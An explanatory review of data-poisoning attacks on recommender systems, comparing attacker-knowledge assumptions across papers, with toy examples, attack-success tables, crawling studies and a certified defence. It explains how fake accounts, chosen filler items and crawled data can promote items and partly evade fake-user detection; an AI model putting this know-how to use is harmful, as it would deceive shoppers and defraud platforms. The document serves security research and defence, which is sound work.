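# Black-box attacks on recommender systems: what attackers can know and how much it matters

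## How recommender systems learn and how fake data misleads them

A recommender system picks a short list of items, such as films, products, songs or videos, for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Most of these systems learn what to show from records of what people did before, and anyone who can open accounts can add to those records. A seller might use a batch of accounts to get a product recommended to more shoppers, or a competitor's product recommended to fewer. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) called this practice shilling and gave a commercial motive for it, which is that producers may profit if false data makes a system recommend their goods more often than their competitors'.

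The attacker usually works from outside the service, which is a black box because it keeps its user records and model private. Researchers who study these attacks therefore have to make assumptions about how much the attacker knows. *Spattack* (2025) criticises several earlier attacks for assuming access to all or much of the interaction history, which real services keep private. Whether that knowledge matters depends on how the recommender uses clicks.

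### From a table of clicks to a recommendation

Recommender systems learn from interaction data, which records which users clicked, bought, watched or rated which items. The data can be laid out as a table with one row per user and one column per item, where nearly every cell is empty. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues (2001), in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, pointed out that even active customers of a large shop may have bought well under 1% of its catalogue, since 1% of two million books is 20,000 books.

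Collaborative filtering recommends items from patterns in this table across many users, without needing descriptions of the items. The milestone guide *RecSys 20×20* (2026) describes an early automated version, GroupLens, which picked Usenet articles for readers in 1994 on the assumption that people who agreed in the past would agree again. An attacker exploits the same assumption by using accounts that agree with many people and then add one more opinion.

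Some cells hold explicit feedback, such as a star rating. Many services have to rely instead on implicit feedback, such as purchases, clicks and viewing time. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) built a television recommender from viewing records alone and explained why such data is hard to interpret. It contains no reliable negatives, since someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. It is also noisy, because a purchase may be a gift and a television may be on while the viewer is asleep.

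Their remedy was to split each observation into two numbers. The preference is 1 if the user consumed the item and 0 otherwise. The confidence is 1 + αr, where r measures how much the user consumed. With α = 40, which worked well in their experiments, one complete viewing gets a weight of 41 and a blank cell gets a weight of 1. Such a system has to rely on positive actions because it has little other evidence. A fabricated complete viewing also gets a weight of 41 unless it is filtered out.

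The simplest way to use the table is to compare its columns. Sarwar and colleagues treated each item as a list of numbers, one per user, and one of their measures of similarity between two items was the cosine of the angle between the lists. Where the entries are just 1 for a click and 0 for none, the cosine comes down to counting:

similarity(A, B) = (users who clicked both) / √(users who clicked A × users who clicked B)

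It runs from 0, when two items have no users in common, to 1, when exactly the same users clicked both.

Suppose a shop has five users and three items. Users 1 to 4 clicked item A, users 1 and 2 also clicked item B, and only user 5 clicked item T. A and B share two users, so their similarity is 2/√(4 × 2) = 0.71, while A and T share none, so theirs is 0. The system will therefore recommend B to a shopper who has clicked only A. In 2003, Amazon described a large-scale system of this kind, based on which products people bought together. Its "Customers who bought this also bought" feature became the template for online shops.

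### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation reaches its recommendations less directly. It became popular through the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in Netflix's rating predictions. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, members of the winning team, describe the basic model. Every user u gets a vector xᵤ and every item i a vector yᵢ, each a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is their dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

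r̂ᵤᵢ = xᵤ · yᵢ

With two entries per vector, a user at (2, −1) and a film at (1.5, 0.5) give 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. Nobody decides in advance what the entries stand for. Training finds them by minimising a squared-error loss over the ratings in the table:

Σ (rᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ (Σ ‖xᵤ‖² + Σ ‖yᵢ‖²)

The first sum penalises wrong predictions of known ratings. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large vectors to keep the model from memorising the few ratings it has. One standard training method fixes the item vectors while it solves for the user vectors, then fixes the user vectors while it solves for the item vectors, and repeats until the values barely change. When it solves for the items, it chooses each item's vector to best fit the scores from the users who rated that item. An obscure item may have only a handful of raters, so a few fake accounts can influence its vector more than the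 real users do.

The dot product remains competitive with newer methods. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, found that a well-tuned dot product substantially outperformed the small neural networks proposed to replace it, and that it also allows fast search through a large catalogue. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, retuned matrix factorisation for implicit feedback on four benchmarks where earlier work had reported poor results for it. The retuned method outperformed each rival method on at least half of the comparisons.

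Production systems are now more complex than this core. *From Sessions to Serving* (Hu, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes how Autodesk's website computes a user vector, compares it with item vectors by cosine to get a shortlist, and ranks the shortlist with a second model. Newer models at the video company Kuaishou differ more from the factorised table, because they generate a short code for each recommended item, one piece at a time, instead of scoring candidates. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system running these models serves an average of 400 million people a day. An attack that works on a factorised table may or may not work on a model that generates item codes.

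### Fake users and their cover

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding data to its training set. Attackers usually poison a recommender with fake users, which are accounts whose interactions they control. The target item is the item whose ranking the attacker wants to change.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides attackers' goals into promoting or demoting particular items, typically a vendor's aim, and degrading the whole service, which it attributes more to rival platforms. Research has concentrated on promotion because, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), an attacker can demote an item by promoting others past it. That is true of a ranked list, but the textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* caution that promotion and demotion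 attacks, though technically similar, do not always work equally well.

A fake user who clicked only T would achieve nothing in the three-item shop, because T would still share no users with A. So fake users interact with other items too. Some of these interactions link the target to items that genuine users like. Others are meant to make the account look like an ordinary customer's. Researchers often call the items in this second group filler items, though some use the term for every item in the profile except the target.

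Three fake users now each click A and T. Seven accounts have then clicked A, four have clicked T, and three have clicked both, so the similarity of A and T becomes 3/√(7 × 4) = 0.57. The similarity of A and B falls to 2/√(7 × 2) = 0.53, although no fake user clicked B, because A now has more clicks that B does not share. T therefore replaces B as the item most similar to A.

The attacker needed to know only that A is popular, not any user's history or any similarity score. Popularity matters because it determines how many users the attack reaches. Suppose the shop shows each user the one unclicked item with the highest total similarity to the items that user has clicked, and shows nothing if every total is zero. Before the attack, no user sees T. Afterwards, users 1 to 4 all see it. If the fake users had linked T to B instead, only users 1 and 2 would have seen it.

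More knowledge would still have been worth something. Say b genuine users clicked B, all of whom also clicked A, while t genuine users clicked T and none of them clicked A. After f fake users click A and T, a little algebra shows that T beats B when

f² > b(t + f)

The number of clicks on A cancels out. With b = 2 and t = 1, two fake users fail (4 against 6) and three succeed (9 against 8). If 2,000 people had clicked B instead of two, the attacker would need 2,001 fake users. An attacker can choose A from a bestseller list, but the list doesn't include b, so an attacker who has only the list can't tell how many fake users the attack needs.

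At the other extreme, the slides give an example in which a single fake user is enough. The recommender predicts a user's rating by copying the rating of the one other user with the most similar tastes. Alice has rated four items 5, 3, 4 and 1. Her closest genuine match, with a correlation of 0.68, gave the target item a 2. The attacker adds an account that rated the same four items 5, 3, 4 and 3 and gave the target a 5. Its correlation with Alice is 0.87, so her predicted rating rises from 2 to 5. Adding one account takes little effort, but the attacker had to know nearly all of Alice's ratings, and the profile works only on people with tastes like hers.

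### Measuring an attack

Studies of these attacks often report the attack size, which is the number of fake users as a percentage of genuine users, and the hit ratio (HR@K), which is the share of genuine users whose top K recommendations include the target item. In the toy shop, the attack size is 3/5, or 60%, and HR@1 for T rises from 0 to 4/5. No real attacker could reach 60% on a large service, so it is more useful to study attack sizes of 1% or less.

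*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) measured this for matrix factorisation. The mechanism resembles the one in the shop. A fake user who shares the tastes of many genuine users gets a vector close to theirs. The fake user's top score for T adds a term to the loss, which training can shrink by moving T's vector until its dot product with the fake user's vector is high. This also raises T's dot products with the vectors of nearby genuine users. Fang and colleagues treated the genuine users' vectors as fixed, calculated how each possible fake rating would shift T's vector, and used the results to choose the filler items. They then drew the filler ratings at random around each item's genuine average so that the profile would look normal.

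One of the paper's datasets held 504,713 Yelp ratings by 11,534 users. The experiment used ten randomly chosen target items and gave each fake user 20 filler items. The attacker had full knowledge of the ratings, the type of model and its settings. With no attack, a target item reached the top ten of 0.15% of users. The table gives this share, called HR@10, under attack for the paper's method and an older one that picks filler items at random.

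| Attack on the Yelp data (Fang and colleagues) | 0.3% fake users | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random filler items | 2.2% | 16.2% | 41.6% | 49.2% | 64.4% |
| Optimised filler items | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| Random, after fake-user detection | 0.2% | 0.6% | 11.4% | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Optimised, after fake-user detection | 2.4% | 4.7% | 18.3% | 39.7% | 45.0% |

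An attack size of 0.5% is about 58 fake accounts. With that many, an average target item went from appearing in about 17 people's recommendation lists to appearing in about 2,600. Most of that gain did not require optimised filler items, since the older attack already reached a hit ratio of 16.2%. Optimising the filler items adds only a few percentage points at attack sizes of 1% and above, but it nearly triples the hit ratio at 0.3%.

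The optimised attack also withstands detection better. For the lower two rows, Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to spot fake users and removed every account it flagged before measuring again. At 0.5%, the random version lost almost all of its effect, while the optimised version kept about a fifth of its effect. They attribute this to how the fake users rate filler items, which in the older random attack differs from how ordinary people rate them. The test favoured the defender, because the classifier's training set contained 800 labelled fake users from the same attack it was meant to catch, which a real service would rarely have.

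These figures assume that the attacker has the model, which is the best case in terms of knowledge. An attacker without it would have to design the profiles on a surrogate, a stand-in recommender trained for the purpose, and hope that they also work on the real one.

### Neighbouring kinds of attack

Attackers can get false data into training through fake users, but a seller can also alter the item's own page. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that change an item's image or rewrite its text where the recommender takes these as input. Such an attack requires control of a listing, which a seller already has, and may need no fake accounts. How well either method works depends on the recommender's design. Autodesk's production system builds each item's vector from its title, description and category data, and learns no separate vector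 for the item. Fake clicks could shift the shared network that turns text into vectors, but T would have no separately learned vector for them to move, which probably makes it harder to promote a single item through clicks.

Wang, Yu and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. In a federated recommender, users' own devices do part of the training and send updates to a central server, so an attacker who controls some devices can poison the model by tampering with the updates directly. A customer of an ordinary shop does not have this access to the training process.

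Unlike attacks that insert fake data, privacy attacks try to extract information from a recommender system. For instance, an attacker might work out what a particular person bought by watching a public list of similar items change from day to day. Such an attack can succeed without changing any recommendations, and it is studied as a privacy problem rather than as manipulation.

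## What counts as black-box: the parts of an attacker's knowledge

The attacker in Fang and colleagues' Yelp experiment knew every rating, the type of model and its settings. A real attacker could lack any of these. Researchers usually call an attack white-box if the attacker sees everything, black-box if the attacker sees little, and grey-box if the attacker sees something in between. They don't agree on where the boundaries lie, so the attackers in two papers on "black-box attacks" can have very different information.

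### Six things an attacker may know

Most attacks start from interaction data, but attackers differ in how much of it they have. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assumes the attacker has all of it, including the value of every rating. Other attackers have only a subset, and some need only summary statistics. *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a survey by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), describes two of the oldest attacks, both of which use such statistics. The random attack draws its filler ratings from the mean and spread of all ratings in the dataset, while the average attack needs the mean and spread for each item.

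Item metadata is mostly public, since a shop has to show its customers titles, pictures and categories. Few threat models mention it. *ToDA* (2024) explicitly rules it out, assuming an attacker who has some interaction data but no information about item features or users' demographics.

Attackers can also know the type of model more or less exactly. An attacker might know only that a service uses some form of collaborative filtering, or that it uses matrix factorisation, or which training algorithm it runs. Lin and colleagues doubt that attackers can learn even the type, because real services combine several models and update them often. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, are less doubtful, and point out that companies such as Amazon and Netflix have published algorithms. They add that most descriptions of the target omit whether it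 filters out suspicious accounts or trains in a way that resists them. Most attackers in the literature optimise their attacks against an undefended system, which Wang, Wu and colleagues think is one reason the attacks fall short.

Papers often don't distinguish between two kinds of parameters. In matrix factorisation, for example, engineers choose the penalty weight λ and the length of the vectors, while training determines the vectors themselves. An outsider might guess the engineers' settings from common practice, but can't guess thousands of learned vectors.

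Outputs are the recommendations that the service displays. Anyone with an account can see their own, and many shops show a list of related products to every visitor. Seeing how often a service recommends an item to everybody else is much harder. Lin and colleagues object to an earlier attack because it needs regular feedback from the target recommender, which they consider impractical for most services. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection in *Reverse Attack*, and they build their own attack entirely on what an ordinary user can view.

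The last part of an attacker's knowledge is when the service updates its model. Fake clicks have no effect until the model is trained on them, but threat models rarely specify whether the attacker knows the schedule. The usual mathematical formulation leaves the schedule out. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, chooses the fake data to work on a model that has finished training on the real and fake data together.

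### Knowledge is separate from capability

Capability covers how many fake users the attacker can run and how much each can do. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes it with three limits, none of which depends on what the attacker knows. If the service has m genuine users, the attacker can add αm fake ones. Each fake user can rate at most B items, and every rating must fall within a fixed range.

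An attacker may know a lot about the data but control few accounts, or know less and control more. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) gives its attacker every rating in the system but only one fake account. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its attacker part of the data and up to 0.1% of the user base, which would be 1,000 accounts on a service with a million users. The paper adds that even a small share of accounts is costly to register and risks being detected as bots.

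Some papers mix knowledge with capability. *ToDA*, for example, lists incomplete data and ignorance of the model under the attacker's "capability". Keeping them separate is useful because an attacker can sometimes trade one for the other. *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs* (Shahrasbi, Mani and colleagues at WalmartLabs, 2020) describes an attacker who uses a fraction ε of the fake accounts for ordinary browsing and records what the service recommends to them. Only the remaining 1 − ε take part in the attack. With 1,000 accounts and ε = 0.2, the attacker gives up the influence of 200 accounts to get better information.

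### The same label for different attackers

Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker has all the real interaction data but no knowledge of the model, and call this grey-box. They reason that platforms seldom disclose their algorithms, whereas an attacker can collect behaviour data through open interfaces or by scraping public profiles. Lin and colleagues make the same assumptions for much the same reason but call the setting black-box, as does *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024). *Single-User Injection* describes knowing all the ratings but nothing about the model as the most common setting in existing studies.

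The labels are reversed when the attacker has only part of the data and no knowledge of the model. Mao and colleagues call this black-box, while Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) call it grey-box in *RecAD*, a software library for comparing attacks. The table lists these and several other definitions. It has no columns for item metadata or the update schedule because none of the definitions covers them.

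| Work | Label | Interaction data | Type of model | Parameters | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | white-box | all | known | known | not mentioned |
| Cheng and colleagues | white-box | not part of the definition | known | known | not mentioned |
| Xie and colleagues | grey-box | all | unknown | unknown | not used |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | grey-box | part | unknown | unknown | not used |
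| Shahrasbi and colleagues | grey-box | part | unknown | unknown | seen |
| Cheng and colleagues | grey-box | not part of the definition | known | unknown | not mentioned |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | partial knowledge | part | known | unknown | not used |
| Lin and colleagues | black-box | all | unknown | unknown | not used |
| Mao and colleagues | black-box | part | unknown | unknown | not used |
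| Zhang and colleagues | black-box | none in advance | collaborative filtering of some kind | unknown | seen |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | black-box | none | unknown | unknown | seen |

"Black-box" therefore covers attackers ranging from those with a complete copy of the ratings to those who start with none. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020) uses the term even more loosely, for any attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target model.

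The labels can also mislead within a single paper. *RecAD* defines white-box as knowing the data, the network structure and the parameters, but its description of the software distinguishes white-box attacks by their access to all the training data. Its results table marks the random attack as white-box, although the text calls it a low-knowledge method, and lists Lin and colleagues' attack as grey-box with 20% of the data. In the test on Amazon game ratings, the three grey-box attacks got the target item into the top 50 for between 23% and 44% of users, while no white-box attack did so for more than 21%.

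Four of the five white-box attacks pick their items by simple rules and would gain nothing from the model's parameters, so this result does not show that knowing less helps. The white-box label referred to the information the experimenters made available, much of which the attacks did not use.

### All the data without the model, or the model without the data

The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box fail most clearly for attackers who know only the data or only the model. Suppose Dana has all the interaction data but knows nothing about the model, while Max knows the model but has no interaction data. Lin and colleagues would call Dana a black-box attacker, while Xie and colleagues would call Dana grey-box. Cheng and colleagues would call Max a white-box attacker because their definition depends only on the model, but *RecAD*'s scheme has no category for Max.

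In the toy shop from the previous section, the target T overtakes item B once f² > b(t + f), where f is the number of fake users and b and t are the numbers of genuine users who clicked B and T. Dana can count b and t, but she doesn't know that the shop compares items by cosine, so she can't tell whether the formula applies. Max knows the formula but not b or t. Neither can work out how many fake users the attack needs. Dana is probably still better placed, because she can train several kinds of recommender on her data and look for fake profiles that work on most of them. Max can't do this until he collects some data.

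The comparison changes if Max's knowledge of the model includes its learned parameters. The vectors of a trained matrix factorisation give a predicted score for every pair of user and item, so Max would have an approximate copy of the table he supposedly lacks. If someone tells Dana the algorithm and its settings, she can train her own copy of the model and approximate the parameters well without a leak.

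The six parts are thus not independent, and a threat model that includes some of them may include others by accident. Wang, Wu and colleagues use this overlap deliberately. Their attacker has part of the data and knows the algorithm, trains a local simulator, and then proceeds as if it had high knowledge of the target. It does have high knowledge of the simulator, but the target recommender learned from more data, so its vectors will differ. Only an experiment can show how much this difference weakens the attack.

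### The case for assuming full knowledge

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the data, the learning algorithm and its parameters. They concede that such complete knowledge "seems extreme" but argue that assuming it allows a robust assessment of how well a system would withstand highly motivated attackers. They also think an attacker could find out the algorithm and even its settings without much difficulty, for instance through an insider, and a service that relied on secrecy would then have underestimated the possible loss.

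They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shahrasbi and colleagues cite the same principle for their white-box test. The analogy is imperfect because a cipher's owner can replace a leaked key in minutes, but a recommender's most valuable secret is years of user behaviour, which nobody can change after a leak. This arguably strengthens the case for planning for leaks, but it also means that a recommender has no small secret, like a key, to protect it after one.

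Full knowledge lets the attacker calculate. In matrix factorisation, suppose fake user f raises a rating of item j slightly while every user's vector stays fixed. Li and colleagues derive how far the item's vector moves for each unit of change in the rating:

(λI + Sⱼ)⁻¹ x_f

Here x_f is the fake user's vector, I is the identity matrix, and Sⱼ is the sum of xᵤxᵤᵀ over all users who rated item j, including fake ones. If vectors had one entry, each rater's entry were 1, and λ were 1, an item with four raters would move by 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and an item with 400 raters would move by 1/401, or about 0.0025.

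This expression uses three of the six parts of knowledge. The attacker needs the interaction data to know who rated the item, the parameters (the learned vectors in Sⱼ and the value of λ), and the model type, because the formula is valid only for this type of model. An attacker who lacks any of these has to estimate it.

The attack starts from random fake ratings and trains the model on the real and fake data together. It then calculates which small changes to the fake ratings would most help the attacker's goal, makes those changes, and trains again, repeating until the ratings settle. Any rating that leaves the permitted range is trimmed back to the limit. The goal can be to spoil predictions generally, to promote or demote chosen items, or a mixture. In one mixture, the attacker promotes an item while disturbing other predictions as little as possible, to leave fewer traces.

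Even so, Li and colleagues optimise only the fake users' ratings. They pick the items to rate at random, because searching over every combination is too hard. Their experiments therefore give a lower bound on the damage a fully informed attacker could do.

### A guarantee for any fake ratings

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how much fake users can change a real user's recommendations. It calls a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r of that user's top N recommendations stay in the list whatever ratings up to e fake users submit. If N is 10, e is 5 and r is 7, five fake accounts can replace at most three of the user's ten recommendations.

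The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows because it covers every possible set of fake ratings. A stolen copy of the model can help an attacker choose a more effective set than guessing would, but the guarantee covers that set too. It does assume a limit on the attacker's capability, of at most e accounts, but Jia and colleagues don't limit how many items each account can rate.

The method trains many small recommenders, each on a random group of users, and combines their recommendations by vote. A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose group includes it. On MovieLens-100k, a film dataset with 943 users, each group has 200 users by default. A single fake user is absent from about 79% of the possible groups, but with ten fake users, an attack size of about 1%, only about 9% of groups contain none of them.

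The guarantee can outlast that decline because the attacker's votes are split among several items. To push a user's most popular recommendation out of the top ten, the attacker must lift ten other items above it. By default each small recommender recommends one item per user, so a vote for one of those ten items can't also count for the other nine. An earlier guarantee, designed for classifiers, doesn't account for this split. When Jia and colleagues adapted it to recommenders and tested it on the largest MovieLens dataset they used, it fell to zero with a single fake user.

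Jia and colleagues also use r to calculate a minimum recommendation quality. A certified precision of 0.3 for top-ten lists means that, under any attack within the limit, at least three of the ten recommendations are items the user liked, averaged over genuine users. The certification has a small chance of error because there are far too many possible groups to train a recommender on each. On the two smaller datasets, they sampled 100,000 groups, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the calculated r is wrong for any user.

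Voting has little effect on accuracy when nobody attacks. On MovieLens-100k, 33.3% of the top ten items recommended by voting were ones the user liked, compared with 33.1% for a single item-based recommender trained on all users. On the larger MovieLens-1M, the shares were 26.3% and 27.0%. The computation required is a more serious obstacle, even though the small recommenders can train in parallel.

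The guarantee does not rule out successful item promotion. Even if nine of every user's ten recommendations survive an attack, the target item could take the tenth place in every list, giving it an HR@10 of 100%. Jia and colleagues claim the guarantee only for attacks that degrade recommendations in general, and leave to future work a bound on how many genuine users could see a promoted item. Their calculation also requires a clean table of ratings, which a service already under attack may not have. When fake users make up a large share of accounts, r can fall to zero.

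### How worst cases can mislead

Many researchers think the full-knowledge attacker is too strong to be informative. *Spattack* objects that services keep interaction data secret, and Zhang and colleagues make the same objection about both the data and the algorithm. Jia and colleagues call their own threat model very strong. It lets a fake user in MovieLens-100k rate all 1,682 films, so a single account could add ratings equal to about 1.7% of all the genuine ones, and a service could easily spot it. A tighter limit on ratings per account might allow a better guarantee.

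Li and colleagues set out to measure what a determined attacker could achieve and made no claim about how common such attackers are, so none of this refutes them. But it is a mistake to take a full-knowledge result as an estimate of everyday risk, because an attacker with the whole table may achieve a higher hit ratio than a seller with a few hundred accounts could.

It can also understate the danger. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack, which starts with neither the data nor the specific algorithm, outperformed attacks that had both. An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra information, so the best fully informed attack can't be weaker than one that needs less. If a fully informed attack does worse in an experiment, it wasn't the best one possible. Surviving a particular white-box attack therefore doesn't show that a service would survive a less informed attacker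 with a better method.

Testing only the worst case, in which the attacker has all the data, can also mislead people about which system to fix. In the earlier example of Alice, the attack took one fake account, but the attacker had to know nearly all her ratings. The attack on the toy shop took three fake accounts and required only a bestseller list to choose which item to copy. A worst-case test makes Alice's recommender look more vulnerable because attacking it takes fewer accounts. If customers' ratings are private and bestseller lists are public, however, the shop may be the easier target.

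## Where an attacker could get interaction data

Nearly every attacker described so far starts with some of the target recommender's interaction data. Papers usually justify this on the grounds that platforms publish reviews or release datasets, that this public data resembles the platform's training data, and that a surrogate model trained on it will therefore resemble the target recommender.

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, say that users' ratings are public on services such as Amazon and Yelp, so an attacker can collect them with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves what it finds. Their attacker has all the ratings by default, though they also test one who knows only 30% of them. Some later papers assume less. Mao and colleagues give the attacker part of the data and point to datasets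 that Amazon and the video game shop Steam have made public. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* points more generally to the "openness nature" of recommender systems.

### What public data leaves out

A review is an interaction that a customer chose to publish, and most interactions are never published. In *FedRecAttack*, Rong, Ye and colleagues (2022) separate private interactions, such as clicks, watches and purchases, from public ones, such as likes, follows and comments. They say that in many cases no more than 5% of interactions are public, but they give no measurement to support this, and the share must vary a lot between services. The distinction still matters, because a recommender may learn mainly from private interactions. Amazon's 2003 system, for example, compared products by who bought them, but a crawler can see only who reviewed them.

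In the toy shop from the first section, 2,000 people had clicked item B, so the attacker needed 2,001 fake users to lift the target past it. If only 5% of those people left a public trace, the attacker would count 100 and wrongly conclude that 101 fake users are enough. An attacker who knew the 5% could scale the count up, but that share isn't public either, and it probably differs from item to item.

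Unequal shares also distort which items look similar. Suppose a fraction p_A of the clicks on item A are public and a fraction p_B of the clicks on item B, independently of each other. The number of people who publicly clicked both shrinks by p_A × p_B, while the two totals shrink by p_A and p_B. On average, then,

public similarity(A, B) ≈ √(p_A × p_B) × true similarity(A, B)

If the same share of buyers reviewed every item, all the similarities would shrink equally and their order would stay the same. But if 9% of B's buyers review it and only 1% of C's do, B's similarity to A will look three times as large, relative to C's, as it really is. People may be more willing to review a novel than a medicine.

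The number of shared buyers visible in reviews also becomes very small. If 5% of each product's buyers review it, two products with 400 buyers in common would have about one person who publicly reviewed both. The real number is probably higher, since people who review one purchase tend to review others.

Rong and colleagues simulated public data by picking interactions at random from each user's history, which avoids the distortion. Their attack worked with as little as 1% of the interactions, but it targeted a federated recommender, in which every participating device receives the current item vectors. The attacker could hold those vectors fixed and use the public interactions only to estimate the users' vectors. An outsider attacking an ordinary shop wouldn't have the item vectors.

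Public records may also be wrong, because a platform can remove some and alter others. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2021) designed an attack for this situation in *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data*. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* that this attack still needs a large portion of the target's data.

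### Old and filtered datasets

Datasets released for research save an attacker from crawling, but each covers only a fixed period. *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, by Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, describes where several standard ones came from. BookCrossing comes from a four-week crawl of a book community in 2004, and FilmTrust from a crawl of a film site in June 2011. The Netflix ratings come from the contest that ended in 2009. The MovieLens ratings come from a service that a research group designed, so an attacker can learn little from them about any commercial platform's customers. None of these datasets includes new products, which may be the ones that sellers most want to promote.

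Anonymising a dataset does little to prevent an attacker from training a surrogate on it. Netflix anonymised its ratings before releasing them, but the data still showed which films the same person had rated, and a surrogate can be trained on that without the person's identity.

Researchers also filter datasets before they test attacks on them. In Aiolli and colleagues' experiments, FilmTrust has 1,507 users and 2,071 films, and ratings fill 1.1% of the table. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, it has 780 users and 721 films, and ratings fill 5.1%. Researchers often make a table denser by dropping users and films with few ratings, and density appears to make attacks easier. A result on "FilmTrust" may therefore depend on the version used, and both versions are much denser than a large shop's table.

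Recent papers make different assumptions about what an attacker can still collect. Mao and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker can get partial data, citing past releases such as the Netflix contest rather than checking what platforms currently display. *AlignPoison* (2026), an attack on recommenders that generate item codes, assumes the attacker has only the catalogue and public popularity signals, such as lists of most-bought products. The attacker has no genuine user's history and has to learn the rest by querying the recommender.

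In *Spattack*, also from 2026, the attacker starts with no real interaction records. The attacker picks a few items that suggest a type of customer, such as medications and canes for older people, and treats the list as such a customer's history. Like Rong and colleagues' attacker, however, the attacker receives the item vectors of a federated recommender.

These choices show which assumptions researchers find plausible, but they are weak evidence about what Amazon or Netflix lets an outsider collect today. A defender would learn more by checking whether the service's own pages list every reviewer, whether each reviewer's profile shows a full history, and how many pages one visitor can open.

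### Crawling on a budget

Aiolli and colleagues complain that most studies take data collection for granted. An attacker has to send a request for each page, and a service that suspects a crawler can ask the visitor to prove they are human, block the address temporarily, or ban it permanently. Since crawling all of a large site may take too many requests, they asked how much an attacker could learn from a small crawl.

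They simulated crawls on seven datasets, ranging from MovieLens-100k to the Netflix data, which has 480,188 users. Each crawl started at one user or item. An item's page listed everyone who had rated it, and a user's page listed everything that user had rated. The crawler then chose which of the newly discovered pages to open next. The simplest strategies were to pick at random or in order of discovery. Others were to pick the page with the most links, judged either by what the crawl had found so far or by the review counts that many sites display next to each item.

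Choosing pages at random did badly everywhere. The strategies that preferred well-connected pages nearly always uncovered more than 60% of the rating graph on the small datasets, although the crawler opened at most 10% of the pages. They did well because a popular item's page lists many users.

The simulation treats the whole table as public, so these percentages overstate how much an attacker could collect. On a service where customers publish 5% of their interactions, a perfect crawl would find only that 5%. Aiolli and colleagues therefore tested how hard it is to collect public data, assuming that the public data and the training data are the same.

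### Finding neighbours and promoting items

The researchers evaluated the crawled data in two ways. In one test, they picked a user, listed the 10 to 200 most similar users according to the crawled data, and compared this list with the one from the full table. The overlap reached 65% on a mid-size dataset and 90% on a small one, after crawls that opened at most 1% of the pages. Each result is an average over only five users.

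A crawl that opened pages in the order it discovered them was surprisingly good at identifying the starting user's neighbours, because the few ratings it found were close to that user. The same test on items was harder for large datasets, and the researchers had to allow longer crawls on the two largest.

The other test used the crawled data to promote a moderately popular item in a nearest-neighbour recommender, which predicts ratings from the 40 most similar neighbours. The attacker opened 0.5% of the pages during the crawl and could then add fake users equal in number to 5% of the genuine ones. Aiolli and colleagues tried five standard attacks: the random attack, the average attack, two versions of the bandwagon attack (which gives popular items high ratings), and a sampling attack (which copies real profiles and adds a top rating for the promoted item).

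All five attacks succeeded on FilmTrust with every type of crawl except the random one, but none succeeded on BookCrossing. On the larger datasets, every attack that relied on crawled data failed, even with fake accounts equal to 5% of the users, which would be about 24,000 accounts for Netflix. The attacks usually raised the target's average predicted rating by about one point, but in most cases this didn't bring it into the top ten. Aiolli and colleagues concluded that crawled data would help a competitor improve its own recommendations, but would not usually be enough for an effective attack with standard methods.

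The two tests differ because identifying a user's neighbours requires only accurate information about a small part of the table, while promotion requires the attacker to change that part for many users at once. Suppose a system predicts Alice's rating of an item as the plain average of 40 neighbours' ratings, which is 3. If a fake user who rates the item 5 replaces a neighbour who rated it 3, the prediction rises to 3.05. Raising it to 4 takes 20 such fake users, and they may not be among Bob's neighbours. Even a prediction of 4 won't put the item in Alice's top ten if ten other items have predictions of 4.5. BookCrossing has 17,631 books that could fill those ten places, while FilmTrust has 2,071 films.

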